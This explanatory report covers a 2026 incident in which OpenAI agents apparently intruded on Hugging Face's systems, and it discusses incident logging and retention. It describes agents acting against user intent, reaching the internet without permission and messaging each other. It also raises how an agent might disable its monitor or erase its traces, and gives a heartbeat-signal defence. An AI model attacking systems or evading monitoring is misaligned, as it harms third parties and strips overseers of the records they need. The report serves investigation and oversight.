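Hugging Face ended the intrusion about two days after it reached production. OpenAI detected the suspicious activity on its side six days after that, and 22 days after its first alert. The two companies connected their investigations through a simple cross-check, which showed that Hugging Face had revoked the credentials in OpenAI's findings.

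OpenAI was slow to respond even though it had records of warning signs. Besides the two alerts, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognize the importance of the agents' messages.

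The messages were on the internal server that supplied agents with ordinary software packages. An operator who recorded only obviously consequential actions might well have left that server out. Many test runs also shared one login for it, so a log that listed only the login couldn't have shown which agent had acted. The shared email account in Zhao's example causes the same problem.

Hugging Face and OpenAI each had only part of the evidence. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Hugging Face, 2026) reconstructs the attack and gives examples of the commands. Its daily totals add up to 17,613 actions, by Dubach's count. But Hugging Face didn't have the agents' instructions or reasoning, which were in OpenAI's records. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI to release the traces, according to *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong,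 2026).

OpenAI gave outsiders some access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two staff members of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found in six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI redacted parts of the report. The researchers write that, apart from the cases they mention, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

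Their review covered only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so both missed alerts fell outside it. Redwood Research adds that the investigators didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication and weren't asked to confirm its claims. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings. For the events at Hugging Face, the victim's logs are still the stronger check, because OpenAI didn't produce them.

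### Incidents that somebody caught

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies anonymously supplied the other two. Five of the cases involved steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from a log in any of the 44 cases, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all.

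That is encouraging, but this collection can only contain incidents that left evidence, so it would probably omit a case where an agent had erased its traces. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or catch.

If an agent switched off its monitor, its later actions might leave no record. An operator can detect the shutdown by having the monitor send a regular signal to a separate machine, which raises an alarm if the signal stops.

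### What investigators ask operators to keep

Public reports of incidents rarely contain enough detail to establish the cause. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that the companies that develop or run agents keep the following and give it to investigators on request:

- complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, with times and identifiers
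- the model's reasoning traces
- the exact versions and settings of the system, with a log of changes, so that investigators can try to reproduce the incident
- the agent's attempted actions with each tool, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use

The tool's state is especially useful for checking a reported action. For the refund, it would include the shop's balance before and after the call. But Ezell and colleagues don't ask for a separate party to write the records, so an investigator may still depend on records from the company whose agent caused the harm. They acknowledge that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings.

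They suggest keeping complete logs for a standard period and extending that period if an investigation begins. Their example is Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policies. They also recommend a longer period from the start for riskier uses, such as agents that help with financial decisions or make purchases from a user's account. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, which may make a full investigation impossible.

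Keeping records for only 30 days would not have been enough in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's account of the agents' earlier behavior begins on May 8, 72 days before its staff detected the suspicious activity in July. Under a strict 30-day limit, all the records from May would have been gone by then.
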